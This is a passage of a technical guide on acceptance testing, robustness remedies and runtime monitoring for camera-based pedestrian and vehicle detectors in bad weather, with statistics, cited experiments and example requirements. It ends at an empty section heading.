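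Applying the rule to raw scores is unfair to the supplier in a different way. If a detector's true detection rate is 95% in all 20 conditions and each test has 100 targets, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 91% by chance.

**A weighted average** combines the scores according to how often each condition occurs in use. If the test images contain a different mix of conditions, testers can reweight the results to match the mix in use. A weighted average is the right way to estimate total misses in service but, like the averages discussed earlier, it can hide a dangerous condition. Wiesbrock gives an example in which a train's detector roughly meets its limit on average but misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. He concludes that the detector must meet the limit for each group.

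A correction for multiple tests makes each test harder to fail. The simplest, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% chance of failing a good detector by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each then has a 0.25% chance of failing a good detector, and the chance of any false failure drops to about 5%. But if the sample stays the same size, inadequate detectors also pass more often. The correction therefore makes sense for a buyer who wants to accuse a supplier of failing in particular conditions, but little sense for one who wants proof that the detector works in all of them.

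Buyers need to adjust the pass criterion when suppliers can make repeated attempts. If each inadequate version of a detector has a 5% chance of passing, and a supplier submits ten of them to fresh tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

For a safety requirement, the worst-condition rule is usually the best of these, provided the test includes enough targets to give a good detector a reasonable chance of passing. The weighted average is a useful second figure for estimating accidents.

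### The rule to agree beforehand

The same test result can pass or fail depending on who has to prove what. Suppose a contract requires a detector to find 70% of buses in fog, and it finds 17 of 23. The bounds below are one-sided, each with a 5% risk of error.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The measured rate must reach 70% | 74% | Pass |
| The lower bound must reach 70%, so the supplier bears the doubt | 55% | Fail |
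| The upper bound must reach 70%, so the buyer bears the doubt | 88% | Pass |

NIST gives an example of an inconclusive result. In a sample of 200 products, 13% were defective, although the limit was 10%. The lower bound on the defect rate was 9.6%, so the test could not reject the claim that the process met the limit. The test did not show that the process met the limit either, because the upper bound, by the same method, is 17.4%. If a missed target can kill someone, the supplier should have to show that the detector meets its limit.

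When the pass decision uses only the measured detection rate, the result of a small test depends heavily on chance. With 100 targets and a pass mark of 95%, a detector whose true detection rate is 93% passes 29% of the time.

For the crossing requirement, which asked for 95% of people with 95% confidence, the agreed rule might say:

- Each person counts once, and no two come from the same encounter.
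- The supplier delivers the network and its threshold before seeing any test image.
- In each of the three listed conditions, the detector may miss at most 10 of 336 people.
- Two people who have not seen the detector's output decide which images are unusable.
- A supplier who fails must wait for a test on new images, and the contract limits the number of attempts.

A detector that finds 98% of people would have a 92% chance of passing in any one condition and a 78% chance of passing in all three. A supplier who finds the risk of failing too high can ask for a larger test. False boxes need a separate pass criterion and their own sample.

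Each of these terms prevents a common error. **Tuning on the test set** means picking the version that does best on it. Suppose a supplier tried ten versions that each find 93% of targets on average. If their results on 100 targets were independent, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one version scored 95% or higher. Versions tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the best score would still overstate that version's detection rate.

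**Changing the threshold after seeing the results** can turn a fail into a pass without improving the detector. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) studied software that estimates shoppers' ages and must flag everyone under 18. They deliberately set the threshold after the test, at the level that caught every under-age person, and warn that this can give optimistic results. To catch all 600 under-age people in one simulation, they had to raise the threshold to an estimated age of 26.9, which also flagged 29% of the adults. Testers can similarly lower an object detector's threshold until it misses nobody in the test, so the pass decision has to take false alarms into account.

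Dropping just a few hard images can raise a detector's score substantially. If a detector finds 88 of 100 pedestrians and the supplier removes eight of the misses as "unreadable", the score rises from 88% to 96% (88 of 92). Some images really are unusable, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that allowing a few failures is partly a way to account for them. They prefer to build a good test set first and then allow no failures. Whichever approach a buyer takes, someone has to judge which images are usable before the detector runs.

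### When every trial is expensive

Hiring people to cross a road in fog costs far more than running software on stored images, so each target in a field trial has to provide more information. Targets that are very easy or very hard to detect add little. AFGROW, a crack-growth software project, gives this advice for inspection trials, where adding many large cracks doesn't make the estimated detection curve more precise. A tester measuring a detector's range should likewise place most people at distances where the detector sometimes misses them.

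Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, criticises changing one factor at a time and recommends choosing test conditions with factorial designs, which combine the factors. Rain, darkness and a dirty lens, each present or absent, give eight combinations. If a tester has 400 targets and puts 50 in each combination, the effect of rain comes from comparing 200 targets in rain with 200 in dry conditions. Changing one factor at a time splits the 400 targets among four conditions, so it compares only 100 with 100, and it never tests combinations such as a dirty lens in the rain.

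Higdon also recommends logistic regression for analysing the results. It adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, which are the number of targets found for each one missed. In the earlier harbour example, the rates of 90% at first, 80% with a new camera and 75% in a new harbour are odds of 9, 4 and 3. For both changes together, the model predicts odds of 4 × 3/9 = 1.33, or a rate of 57%. This is closer to the example's 55% than the 65% from adding the two losses.

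A half-size design would test only four of the eight combinations, chosen so that each factor is present in two. This saves money, but it cannot separate the effect of rain from the extra harm that darkness and a dirty lens cause together, so it suits an early search for the factors that matter rather than a final test. Higdon demonstrated the benefits on simulated results, so the savings in a real trial could differ.

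**Sequential tests** save targets by stopping as soon as the result is clear. *System comparison procedures for automatic target recognition systems* proposes one, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, for comparing two recognisers, because collecting images takes so much time and money. A version for a single detector keeps a running score after h hits and m misses:

$$S = h\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + m\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

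Here p₁ is a detection rate that should pass and p₀ one that should fail. If p₁ is 98% and p₀ is 90%, each hit adds 0.085 to S and each miss subtracts 1.61. To keep the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a detector at about 5% each, the test passes it when S reaches 2.94 and fails it when S falls to −2.94. A detector with no misses passes after 35 hits, and each miss raises the number of hits needed by about 19.

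The sequential test needs about 52 targets on average for a detector that finds 98% of them, and about 31 for one that finds 90%. A fixed test with similar risks needs 89. The tester can check the score after every target because the calculation allows for it, which was not true of the crack inspector's second chance. But the targets must still be independent, and an unlucky run of results can make the test longer than a fixed one, so the plan should set a maximum number of targets and say whether the detector passes or fails if the trial reaches it without a decision.

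## Making a detector more robust

A detector that fails a fog test because it misses pedestrians may not need retraining. The developer can first rerun it with the confidence threshold near zero. If boxes appear around the missed pedestrians, changing the threshold may be enough, as the next section explains. If none appear, the developer can show the images to a few people. If they can't find the pedestrians either, the images probably don't contain enough information to detect them, and only adding another sensor or driving more slowly will help. The remedies below are listed roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

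### Averaging two sets of weights

The cheapest remedy needs no new images and no further training. Developers often make a thermal detector by fine-tuning a network that was first trained on colour photographs. In the camera-fault tests described earlier, this raised the clean score but removed some of the robustness the network already had. Medeiros and colleagues recover much of it with WiSE-OD, a method that averages the two versions weight by weight:

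$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{colour}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{thermal}}$$

Here θ is the set of all the network's weights and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.8 before fine-tuning and 0.4 after it, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.6. The result is one network of the original size, so it runs no slower. The method probably works because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Two networks trained from different starting points would usually store their features in different places, so averaging their weights would damage the features of both.

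The table gives the AP50 of Faster R-CNN on LLVIP-C, the set of artificially degraded thermal images of pedestrians.

| Version | Clean | Mean of 14 corruptions | Low contrast | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (λ = 0) | 0.712 | 0.410 | 0.475 | 0.040 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.939 | 0.758 | 0.506 | 0.663 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.751 | 0.106 | 0.851 |
| Fine-tuned (λ = 1) | 0.937 | 0.564 | 0.000 | 0.877 |
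| Frozen feature network | 0.918 | 0.710 | 0.515 | 0.654 |

Equal weighting raised the mean from 0.564 to 0.751, and the clean score rose too. The mean also improved for the other two detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, and for all three detectors on the car images of FLIR-C.

The exception is low contrast, where the averaged network scored only 0.106, against 0.515 for a version trained with its feature network frozen and only the later layers updated. Setting λ to 0.2 raises the averaged network's score to 0.506 but lowers it on pixelated images. The developer should therefore choose λ for the faults the camera actually has, using images kept out of the final test. Averaging also helps little where both versions fail. In simulated snow on FLIR-C, the two versions scored 0.098 and 0.079, and the averaged network scored 0.139.

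### Adding faults to the training images

Developers can also retrain the network on images that software has degraded. The training error from the first section becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(c_i(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where c_i is a fault chosen at random for each image, often including no fault at all. The labels y_i stay the same, so nobody has to draw new boxes.

Training on degraded images works well when the test images have the same kind of degradation. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, trained three sizes of YOLO11 to find drones, replacing 30% to 100% of the clear training images with foggy copies. Training on foggy images improved all three sizes' performance in fog, and the exact share of foggy images mattered much less than including some. But the same simulator made the fog for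 training and testing, so these are best-case results.

Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, tested on real weather. They trained YOLOv5 on American driving images and measured its mean average precision on DAWN, the set of real bad-weather traffic images described earlier. (The clear test images come from another collection.)

| Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
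|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, moved, resized and flipped | 0.474 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.472 |
| The same, with colour changes, blur and blended images | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| Plus weather drawn by physical formulas | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Plus weather painted by a generative network | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| Plus weather copied from the style of real images | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 |
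| Plus real bad weather | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 |

Ordinary colour changes and blur, which take very little computation, produced most of the gain. The best simulated weather added at most 0.011 to that. The generative network made results slightly worse in fog and rain, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that it altered the images too much. Newer generators may do better. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) add weather to images with a diffusion model that follows written instructions, and report that this makes detectors more robust on real driving images.

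**Faults that were not in the training set** are a harder test. In *Shifting Focus by Reliability*, Shi, Li and He (2026) took a detector that combines visible and thermal images, froze its weights, and trained small corrections to them on 19 simulated faults. One version applies the same correction to every image. Another, PG-FM, estimates the type and severity of the fault in each image and adjusts the correction to suit. The table gives AP50 on four new faults, each affecting one camera while the other stays clean.

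| New fault | No correction | Same correction for all | PG-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise, thermal | 0.291 | 0.500 | 0.543 |
| Zoom blur, visible | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.735 |
| Barrel distortion, visible | 0.279 | 0.501 | 0.694 |
| Blue blackout, visible | 0.371 | 0.524 | 0.632 |

The gains did carry over, but each new fault closely resembles one of the 19. Impulse noise resembles dead pixels, for example, and zoom blur resembles motion blur. PG-FM also improved detection by 0.037 to 0.167 on three collections of unaltered images from other cameras. This result is more encouraging than that of the earlier experiment with artistic styles, which brought only a small gain in real weather.

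A developer who has the clean original of each degraded image can use both to train a more robust detector. Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, runs a "teacher" network on the clean image and trains a second network to produce similar features from the noisy copy. This raised mean average precision on new noisy images to 0.194, from 0.181 with training on the noisy images alone. On ACDC, the Swiss collection of images taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the score rose from 0.117 to 0.136, although neither version had trained on images with added weather. Pham trained each version once and gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

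### Using unlabelled images from the new conditions

An operator whose cameras run all winter may have thousands of hours of unlabelled snow footage. *DA-RAW* (2023) adapts detectors to such real images. Training on simulated weather is less effective because real weather is more complex and varied.

One common approach is self-training, in which the detector runs on the new images and then trains further on its most confident boxes as if they were correct labels. Another approach trains a small extra network to tell from the detector's features whether an image came from the old or new conditions, while the detector trains to produce features that make the two indistinguishable. If this succeeds, the layers that find pedestrians receive similar features in both conditions.

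Self-training can worsen a detector's existing weaknesses. If 100 pedestrians appear in the foggy images and the detector finds only 50 of them with high confidence, the other 50 get no box. Unless the developer masks out doubtful areas, training then treats those 50 as background and lowers their scores further. Matching features can also fail if the clear images show busy streets and the foggy ones show nearly empty streets, because the detector may reduce the difference by producing similar features for empty road and people. The developer needs a few hundred labelled images from the new conditions to notice either problem.

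### Collecting labelled images from the failing condition

Labelled images of the real condition avoid the guesswork. Gupta and colleagues conclude that training on real weather worked best, but their figures support this only in fog and snow. In rain, the detector trained on real weather scored 0.474, the lowest of any version trained with the same colour changes and blur, and 0.032 below the version trained on no bad weather. Averaged over fog, rain and snow, the version with copied styles did best, scoring 0.510 against 0.502 for the version trained on real weather.

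Chance may explain part of this, since each version was trained once and DAWN contains only about 200 rainy images. The rain in the American training images may also look different from the rain in DAWN. Either way, "rain" is too broad for a collection plan. The new images should come from the production camera, in its normal position, at the rainfall rates in the requirement.

A small set of new images can also have little effect on training if the old images far outnumber it. If a developer adds 200 foggy images to 10,000 clear ones, only 2% of the training images show fog. Showing each foggy image ten times per pass raises that to 17%, but the network may then memorise those 200 scenes. Short recordings from 50 foggy mornings are usually better than long recordings from two, because the scenes vary more.

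### Restoring the image before detection

A developer can put another network in front of the detector to remove fog, rain or noise from its input, instead of changing the detector. This seems attractive when only the supplier can retrain the detector.

Restoring images often does not improve detection. Gupta and colleagues ran 17 restoration methods on the images from DAWN, and only two raised mean average precision, from 0.506 to 0.508 in fog and from 0.472 to 0.477 in snow. All seven methods for removing rain lowered it, and one for fog cut it to 0.273. Many of the restored images nevertheless looked better to people.

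One reason is that developers usually train restoration networks to match the whole clean image. A distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 tall covers 0.04% of a 640 × 640 image, so smoothing the person away along with the rain barely increases the training error. Restoration can also add false details. *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) shows one image in which removing the rain changed a correct "cow" label to a more confident "horse", and another in which it produced a car that wasn't there.

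Newer restoration networks do better on average. In Pham's test on 198 rainy images from DAWN, one such network raised average precision from 0.358 to 0.382. But when it was used on 2,400 artificially degraded images, the detector missed more objects or had a lower F-score in 18% of cases. Pham therefore added a small program that predicts whether restoring an image will help the detector, and passes on the original if not. For blur and rain, which were not in the program's training data, this cut the share of images made worse from 18.3% to 11.6%, with an average precision of 0.507, compared with 0.513 when every image was restored. On the rainy DAWN images, it kept 78% of the gain from restoration.

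Some published gains are far larger. In *Robust ADAS* (2024), restoration raised YOLOv8n's mean average precision in extreme fog from 0.04 to 0.70. The detector had trained only on clear images, and the restoration network had trained on fog from the same software that made the test images. The gain shows that the network can remove that software's fog, but real fog could be quite different.

Pouladi and colleagues tested whether restoration still helps a detector trained on fog. The table gives tracking accuracy for one drone video in the thickest simulated fog. Accuracy is 1 minus the number of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups per true target.

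| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | Clear | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| YOLO11n | Half foggy | 0.566 | 0.663 |
| YOLO11n | All foggy | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| YOLO11s | Clear | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| YOLO11s | Half foggy | 0.578 | 0.108 |

Image restoration substantially improved the detectors that had not been trained on foggy images. It sometimes made the others much worse, presumably because a restored image looks like neither the clear nor the foggy training images. A single video is weak evidence, but Pouladi and colleagues found the same general pattern in their detection tests. Retraining the detector, where possible, should probably come first.

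**Training the restoration network and the detector together** removes part of the mismatch, because the detector's errors then guide the restoration. *GDIP* (2022) uses this approach to learn how strongly to apply several image-processing steps. *HalluciDet* (2023) converts thermal images into a form that a colour-image detector can use, and enhances only the people instead of reconstructing the whole scene. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports that its joint method beats earlier ones by 0.020 to 0.029 in mean average precision on real haze and darkness. These methods lose the main convenience of restoration, since the developer needs access to the detector's weights or at least its gradients.

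Restoration also takes time. Shi and colleagues measured 327 to 345 milliseconds for two restoration networks on a desktop graphics card, compared with about 2 milliseconds for PG-FM. PG-FM was also more accurate under noise, motion blur and rain. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres in a third of a second. In the wet-road braking example, that delay would take up about two-thirds of the time available to find the pedestrian.

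### Starting from a larger pretrained network

If retraining the existing network doesn't help enough, the developer can replace it with one pretrained on far more images. Those images cover many kinds of weather, places and cameras, which helps explain why such networks score high on COCO-O. However, the largest of these networks are too slow for a car.

Fine-tuning can erode the advantage of a pretrained network, and freezing the pretrained features does not reliably prevent this. In the tests by Medeiros and colleagues, freezing raised the mean score on degraded images in three of six combinations of detector and dataset and lowered it in the other three. RetinaNet's score on FLIR-C, for example, fell from 0.427 to 0.367. Averaging the weights helped in all six, so it is worth trying on a large network as well.

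### Adding a second camera

Adding a thermal camera can supply information that a visible-light camera did not record, which training cannot do. It is also the most expensive remedy in this section, because every vehicle needs new hardware and someone has to keep the two cameras aligned. Software can combine the cameras' images at three stages.

**Early fusion** stacks the images before the network processes them. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so adding a thermal image gives four. This adds little computing time, but the first filters combine pixels at the same position, so the images must line up almost exactly.

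**Middle fusion** runs a separate feature network on each image and combines the features, so the detector can rely more on one camera than the other in different parts of the scene. *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) describes earlier designs that estimate how bright the scene is and weight the two sets of features accordingly.

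**Late fusion** runs two complete detectors and combines their boxes. If the cameras' errors are independent and a box is otherwise as likely to be right as wrong, two calibrated scores p₁ and p₂ for the same pedestrian combine to

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Combining scores of 0.6 and 0.7 as if their errors were independent gives 0.78, so two doubtful detections can produce a fairly confident one. Heavy rain degrades both images, so the errors are not independent and the combined score is too high.

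### Gains by day and night

Fusion should help a visible-light detector most at night and a thermal detector most by day, when the visible image shows colour and texture. The published evidence is consistent with the expected benefit at night. Shi and colleagues list seven fused detectors tested on KAIST, a collection of paired street images, and all seven missed fewer pedestrians at night than by day. The one they built on, ICAFusion, had an average miss rate of 12.4% by day and 5.5% at night, but its figure for both together is 12.8%, higher than either, so the split needs some caution. Visible-light detectors did far worse at night than by day in the tests described earlier. However, the night scenes in KAIST may be easier, and the comparison includes no single-camera detectors.

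Raghavan and colleagues compare one camera with two, but without running a detector. For birds and drones 12 to 16 pixels across, their upper limit on the classification error was 0.148 with visible features, 0.198 with infrared features and 0.046 with both. Some of that improvement could come just from using more features.

The gain from adding a second camera can also be very small. ICAFusion, which uses both visible and thermal images, scored an AP50 of 0.828 on aligned FLIR images. Faster R-CNN with averaged weights scored 0.822 using only the thermal images from what appears to be the same collection. The detectors differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the visible camera adds, but a buyer should ask for the detector's score with each camera alone before paying for two.

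### When one camera moves or fails

*Strip-Fusion* (2026) attributes misalignment to cameras that sit in different places and differ in resolution or field of view. Suppose two cameras sit 10 centimetres apart and each pixel covers 0.67 thousandths of a radian, as in the small thermal camera used earlier. A person 10 metres away then appears 15 pixels further to one side in one image than in the other, but for a person 40 metres away the difference is 4 pixels. Shifting one image by a fixed amount can therefore correct the error at only one distance. A knock that turns one camera by 0.3 degrees adds a shift of about 8 pixels at every distance.

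When Shi and colleagues shifted one image relative to the other without adding any other fault, ICAFusion's AP50 fell from 0.828 to 0.783 at 2 pixels, 0.614 at 4 and 0.285 at 8. PG-FM hardly helped, because both images were still sharp and it detected no fault to correct. A given shift affects small targets most. In the paired bird and drone images, Raghavan and colleagues estimate that about one pair in six is misaligned by more than the width of a typical target. *Strip-Fusion* handles misalignment by detecting objects separately for each camera and matching the boxes afterwards.

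A failed camera can do almost as much damage. When the visible image became a blank blue frame, ICAFusion scored 0.371, although the thermal image was perfect and a thermal detector alone can score about 0.78 on such images. Training with simulated faults, including blackouts, raised the score only to 0.632. A tester can check for this weakness by giving the detector a black image in place of one camera's image, as *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions* (2024) does. That test also blacks out the sides of one image to imitate cameras with different fields of view.

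Late fusion is probably safer when one camera fails, because the other still has a complete detector. Shi and colleagues compared ICAFusion with ProbEn, a late-fusion method that combines the boxes of separate detectors. ProbEn scored lower on clean FLIR images (0.796 against 0.828) but higher when both images had random faults (0.454 against 0.405).

### Clean performance and the repeat test

Improving a detector's accuracy in bad weather may reduce it in good weather. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, say that existing methods for making detectors robust often bring limited gains on infrared images while lowering clean accuracy. Averaging weights raised the clean score as well, so this loss isn't inevitable, but even a small one matters when most driving happens in clear weather.

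Suppose a remedy raises the share of pedestrians detected in fog from 55% to 65% but lowers it in clear air from 95% to 94%. If 5% of encounters happen in fog, the overall miss rate rises from 7.0% to 7.45%. The remedy would reduce total misses only if the clear-air loss stayed below about half a percentage point. A buyer might still prefer the new version if the requirement sets a minimum detection rate in fog that the old one couldn't meet.

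A higher average score can also hide new misses. In Pham's teacher experiment, the new detector had the higher average score, yet it missed 976 (12%) of the 8,091 objects that the old one had found in noisy images. Some of these losses might have occurred after any retraining. Whatever the cause, a new version may miss a pedestrian that the old one reliably found in snow, so a supplier who has fixed the fog problem has to repeat the tests for snow, darkness and clear air too. The supplier first has to set the threshold again, because the fix will have changed the confidence scores. The repeat tests also need new images, as any second attempt does.

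## Monitoring the detector in use

Passing every repeat test shows only that a detector works in the conditions its requirement lists. The crossing requirement covers daylight fog with visibility of 100 to 200 metres. In thicker fog, the car must warn the driver and slow to 20 km/h, so it needs a way to detect when the fog is too thick. A runtime monitor is a component that estimates, while the detector is running, whether the detector's output is still reliable.

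### What a monitor can measure

A light sensor, rain sensor or visibility meter can measure surrounding conditions in the same units as the requirement, and it keeps working even if the camera fails. But a visibility meter can't detect mud on the camera lens, and a weather station 10 kilometres away may miss a fog bank in the next valley.

Software can detect the effects of both mud and fog by estimating the blur, noise and contrast of each image. But most quality scores predict how good an image looks to people, and detectors don't always fail on images that people rate poorly.

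A monitor can compare the network's features for each new image with those for clean or familiar images. This uses information closer to what the detector relies on.

Low confidence scores in the detector's output, or a car that vanishes for one frame and then returns, can indicate trouble. But thick fog may result in no boxes, just as an empty road does, and the output alone doesn't distinguish the two. High scores don't prove safety either, because a detector can be overconfident, as the Air Force recogniser was.

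*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* compares the last three kinds on COCO photographs degraded by software. The table gives the share of pairs of one clean and one degraded image in which the monitor scored the degraded image worse. Guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | Mildest faults | Strongest faults |
|---|---|---|
| Output: confidence of the top boxes | 53% | 78% |
| Image quality: ARNIQA | 74% | 86% |
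| Features: activation histograms | 64% | 86% |
| Features: degradation manifold | 89% | 97% |

Confidence was almost useless for mild faults. That matters less than it seems, because mild faults also do less harm to detection.

### How the degradation manifold works

The method in the last row adds a small network that runs alongside the detector and leaves the detector itself unchanged.

1. The software takes features from five or six depths of a detection network, because noise mainly affects the early layers and severe damage reaches the later ones.
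2. The small network condenses them into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and scales it to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. For training, software takes two different clean photographs and applies the same random chain of faults to both, such as blur followed by compression. Training pulls their embeddings together and pushes them away from those of images with other faults. The two photographs show different scenes, so the network has to learn the fault and ignore the scene.
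4. The average embedding of clean training images becomes the reference point, μ.
5. In use, the monitor calculates how far the embedding z of each new image x points away from the reference:

$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)\cdot\mu$$

6. The developer sets a limit using clean images, for example the score that 5% of them exceed. The monitor warns when S is above it.

A score of 0 means the two directions match, and 1 means they are at right angles. A manifold is roughly a smooth surface, and the name refers to how the embeddings are arranged by type and severity of fault.

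The next table uses the same measure for real weather. Each test compares clear images with bad-weather images from the same collection. The last column shows the results when simulated weather is added to the faults used in training.

| Collection | Weather | Without simulated weather | With simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
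| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| BDD100K | Heavy rain | 65.0% | 88.5% |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 85.3% | 95.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 91.0% | 97.3% |

Simulated weather helped in all seven tests, but a monitor that scores above 80% can still miss most foggy images. Suppose the scores of clear and foggy images each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the developer accepts warnings on 5% of clear images. A monitor that correctly ranks 81.5% of pairs of one clear and one foggy image would flag only about 35% of the foggy images. At 97.3%, it would flag about 86%.

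The tests were also easier than real driving. The researchers removed rainy images with only weak signs of rain, such as a wet road, and left out the light-weather images in DSERT-RoLL because the boundary with clear weather was too ambiguous. But a car entering a fog bank has to handle that boundary. A new camera may also need a new limit.

The monitor carried over to new scenes. After training on COCO, it ranked 83% to 95% of pairs correctly on five collections of driving, traffic and drone images with the mildest software faults. But a monitor that does not respond to the scene can't warn that the car has entered a country whose buses were not in the detector's training data.

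### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images come from unfamiliar conditions. The detector misses a person in 20 of those images and in 30 of the 900 familiar ones. A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions perfectly would flag only the 100 unfamiliar images, so it would catch just 20 of the 50 failures, and 80 of its warnings would be needless.

A monitor can give needless warnings when an image has changed a great deal but still contains what the detector needs, such as a person in a dark coat against snow. It can also miss failures on ordinary images that are hard for the detector, such as one of a person in a dark coat against a dark wall on a clear day. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* acknowledges both problems and describes its score as a warning about imaging conditions, not a calibrated prediction of failure. Some older methods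 also confuse unfamiliar scenes with degraded images, and can flag a clean image of a new scene while accepting a degraded image whose fine texture resembles the training images.

A buyer should therefore test a monitor against the detector's misses as well as against weather labels. The tester runs the monitor and the detector on the same labelled recordings and counts how many misses came with a warning. The percentages in the tables above do not measure this.

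### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

If the boxes are still there in fog but their scores have fallen, the system can respond by lowering the confidence threshold. Taylor and colleagues choose a threshold for each kind of weather with a method called conformal risk control. For fog, it needs n labelled foggy images. At each possible threshold τ, the software calculates the share of objects missed in each image and averages these shares to get R(τ). It then picks the highest threshold for which

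$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the permitted miss rate. The term 1/(n+1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With α at 20% and 128 foggy images, the average miss rate on those images can be at most 19.4%. With 20 images it can be at most 16%, and with four the detector can't miss anything.

The expected share of objects missed in a new foggy image is guaranteed to be at most α. This holds for any network and any number of images large enough to satisfy the formula. The proof assumes that the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 images in the collection that includes it. Its expected miss rate is then the average over all of them, and the formula keeps that average within α even if the new image has the worst possible miss rate.

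This method produced the DAWN results described earlier, in which separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate just under 20% in all of them. Taylor and colleagues randomly split the images in half 200 times, setting the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. With a single threshold for all weather, the miss rate in fog exceeded 20% in 98% of the splits.

The main assumption, called exchangeability, is that the new image resembles a random draw from the calibration images. A car driving in fog for an hour records the same fog in every frame, and that fog may be thicker than any in the calibration images. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that nobody can calculate in practice.

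The guarantee is also weaker than the crossing requirement in two ways. First, it limits only the average miss rate over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate at a particular threshold may exceed α, and there is no 95% confidence that it won't. Second, it gives equal weight to each image rather than each person. If the detector misses the only person in one image and finds all nine in another, the average miss rate is 50%, although it missed one person in ten.

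Some targets cannot be met at any threshold. Taylor and colleagues found that 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even with the threshold near zero, so no threshold could meet the crossing requirement, which allows at most 5% to be missed.

Adjusting the threshold by weather can hold misses to a limit, but it produces the false alarms described earlier, between 1.6 and 117 per image. The crossing requirement allows one per 1,000 images, so even the lowest result is 1,600 times the allowed rate. When Taylor and colleagues instead assigned a fixed penalty to each miss and each false alarm, the total penalty with separate thresholds for each kind of weather was 0.98 to 1.03 times the total with a single threshold, so adjusting by weather did not give a better balance between the two errors.

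The system must also select the right threshold for the current weather. The researchers tried to estimate the weather from the camera but could not isolate fog, so a car would probably need a separate visibility sensor. Their newer rule, which keeps or drops each box according to its estimated probability of being real, needs no weather label. They have planned the guarantee for that rule but have not yet tested it.

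### Writing a requirement for the monitor

The monitor needs limits on missed warnings, needless warnings and delay. The limit on missed warnings should come from the risk of the detector and the monitor together. If their errors are independent, the overall share of pedestrians to whom the car fails to respond in time is

$$R = (1-q)\,m_c + q\,\big[(1-w)\,m_f + w\,r\big]$$

Here q is the share of encounters that happen in fog too thick for the detector, m_c and m_f are its miss rates in acceptable conditions and in that fog, and w is the chance that a warning comes in time. The chance that the car still fails to respond after a warning has slowed it down is r.

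Suppose 5% of encounters happen in thick fog and r is 2%. The detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in acceptable conditions and 40% in the fog, and the buyer accepts an overall miss rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.48% |
| Warns in 80% of fog encounters, regardless of whether the detector works | 0.96% |
| Warns in 80% of fog encounters, but fails only when the detector also misses | 1.56% |

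If the monitor's errors are independent of the detector's, the monitor has to warn in at least 78% of the fog encounters. The last row shows the effect of dropping that assumption. Both monitors miss the same number of warnings, but the second misses them when the detector has also failed. A monitor that uses the detector's own camera and features could easily have this fault. The requirement therefore needs a separate limit on encounters in which both the detector and the monitor fail.

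If 5% of clear images trigger a warning and the camera takes ten images per second, the driver gets 1,800 needless warnings an hour. Requiring eight of the last ten images to exceed the limit removes isolated errors, but it adds up to about a second of delay, or 14 metres at 50 km/h. It also doesn't prevent a needless warning when a dark underpass puts all ten images over the limit. Testers should therefore count needless warnings over whole drives.

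The version below continues the crossing example, with invented numbers.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Missed warnings | In daylight fog with visibility below 80 m, warn before the car would have to brake in at least 80% of encounters with a pedestrian. |
| Joint failures | In the same fog, the detector misses the pedestrian and no timely warning comes in at most 8% of encounters. |
| Needless warnings | In the listed conditions, with visibility above 120 m, give at most one per 10 hours of driving. |
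| Delay | Warn within 1 second of visibility falling below 80 m. |
| Confidence | Show the first three figures with 95% confidence. |

The gap between 80 and 120 metres allows for the difficulty of measuring visibility precisely. To show that the limit on joint failures is met, the tester would need 36 independent fog encounters without a joint failure, spread over many mornings. The tester would also need 30 hours of driving without a needless warning.

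### What should follow a warning

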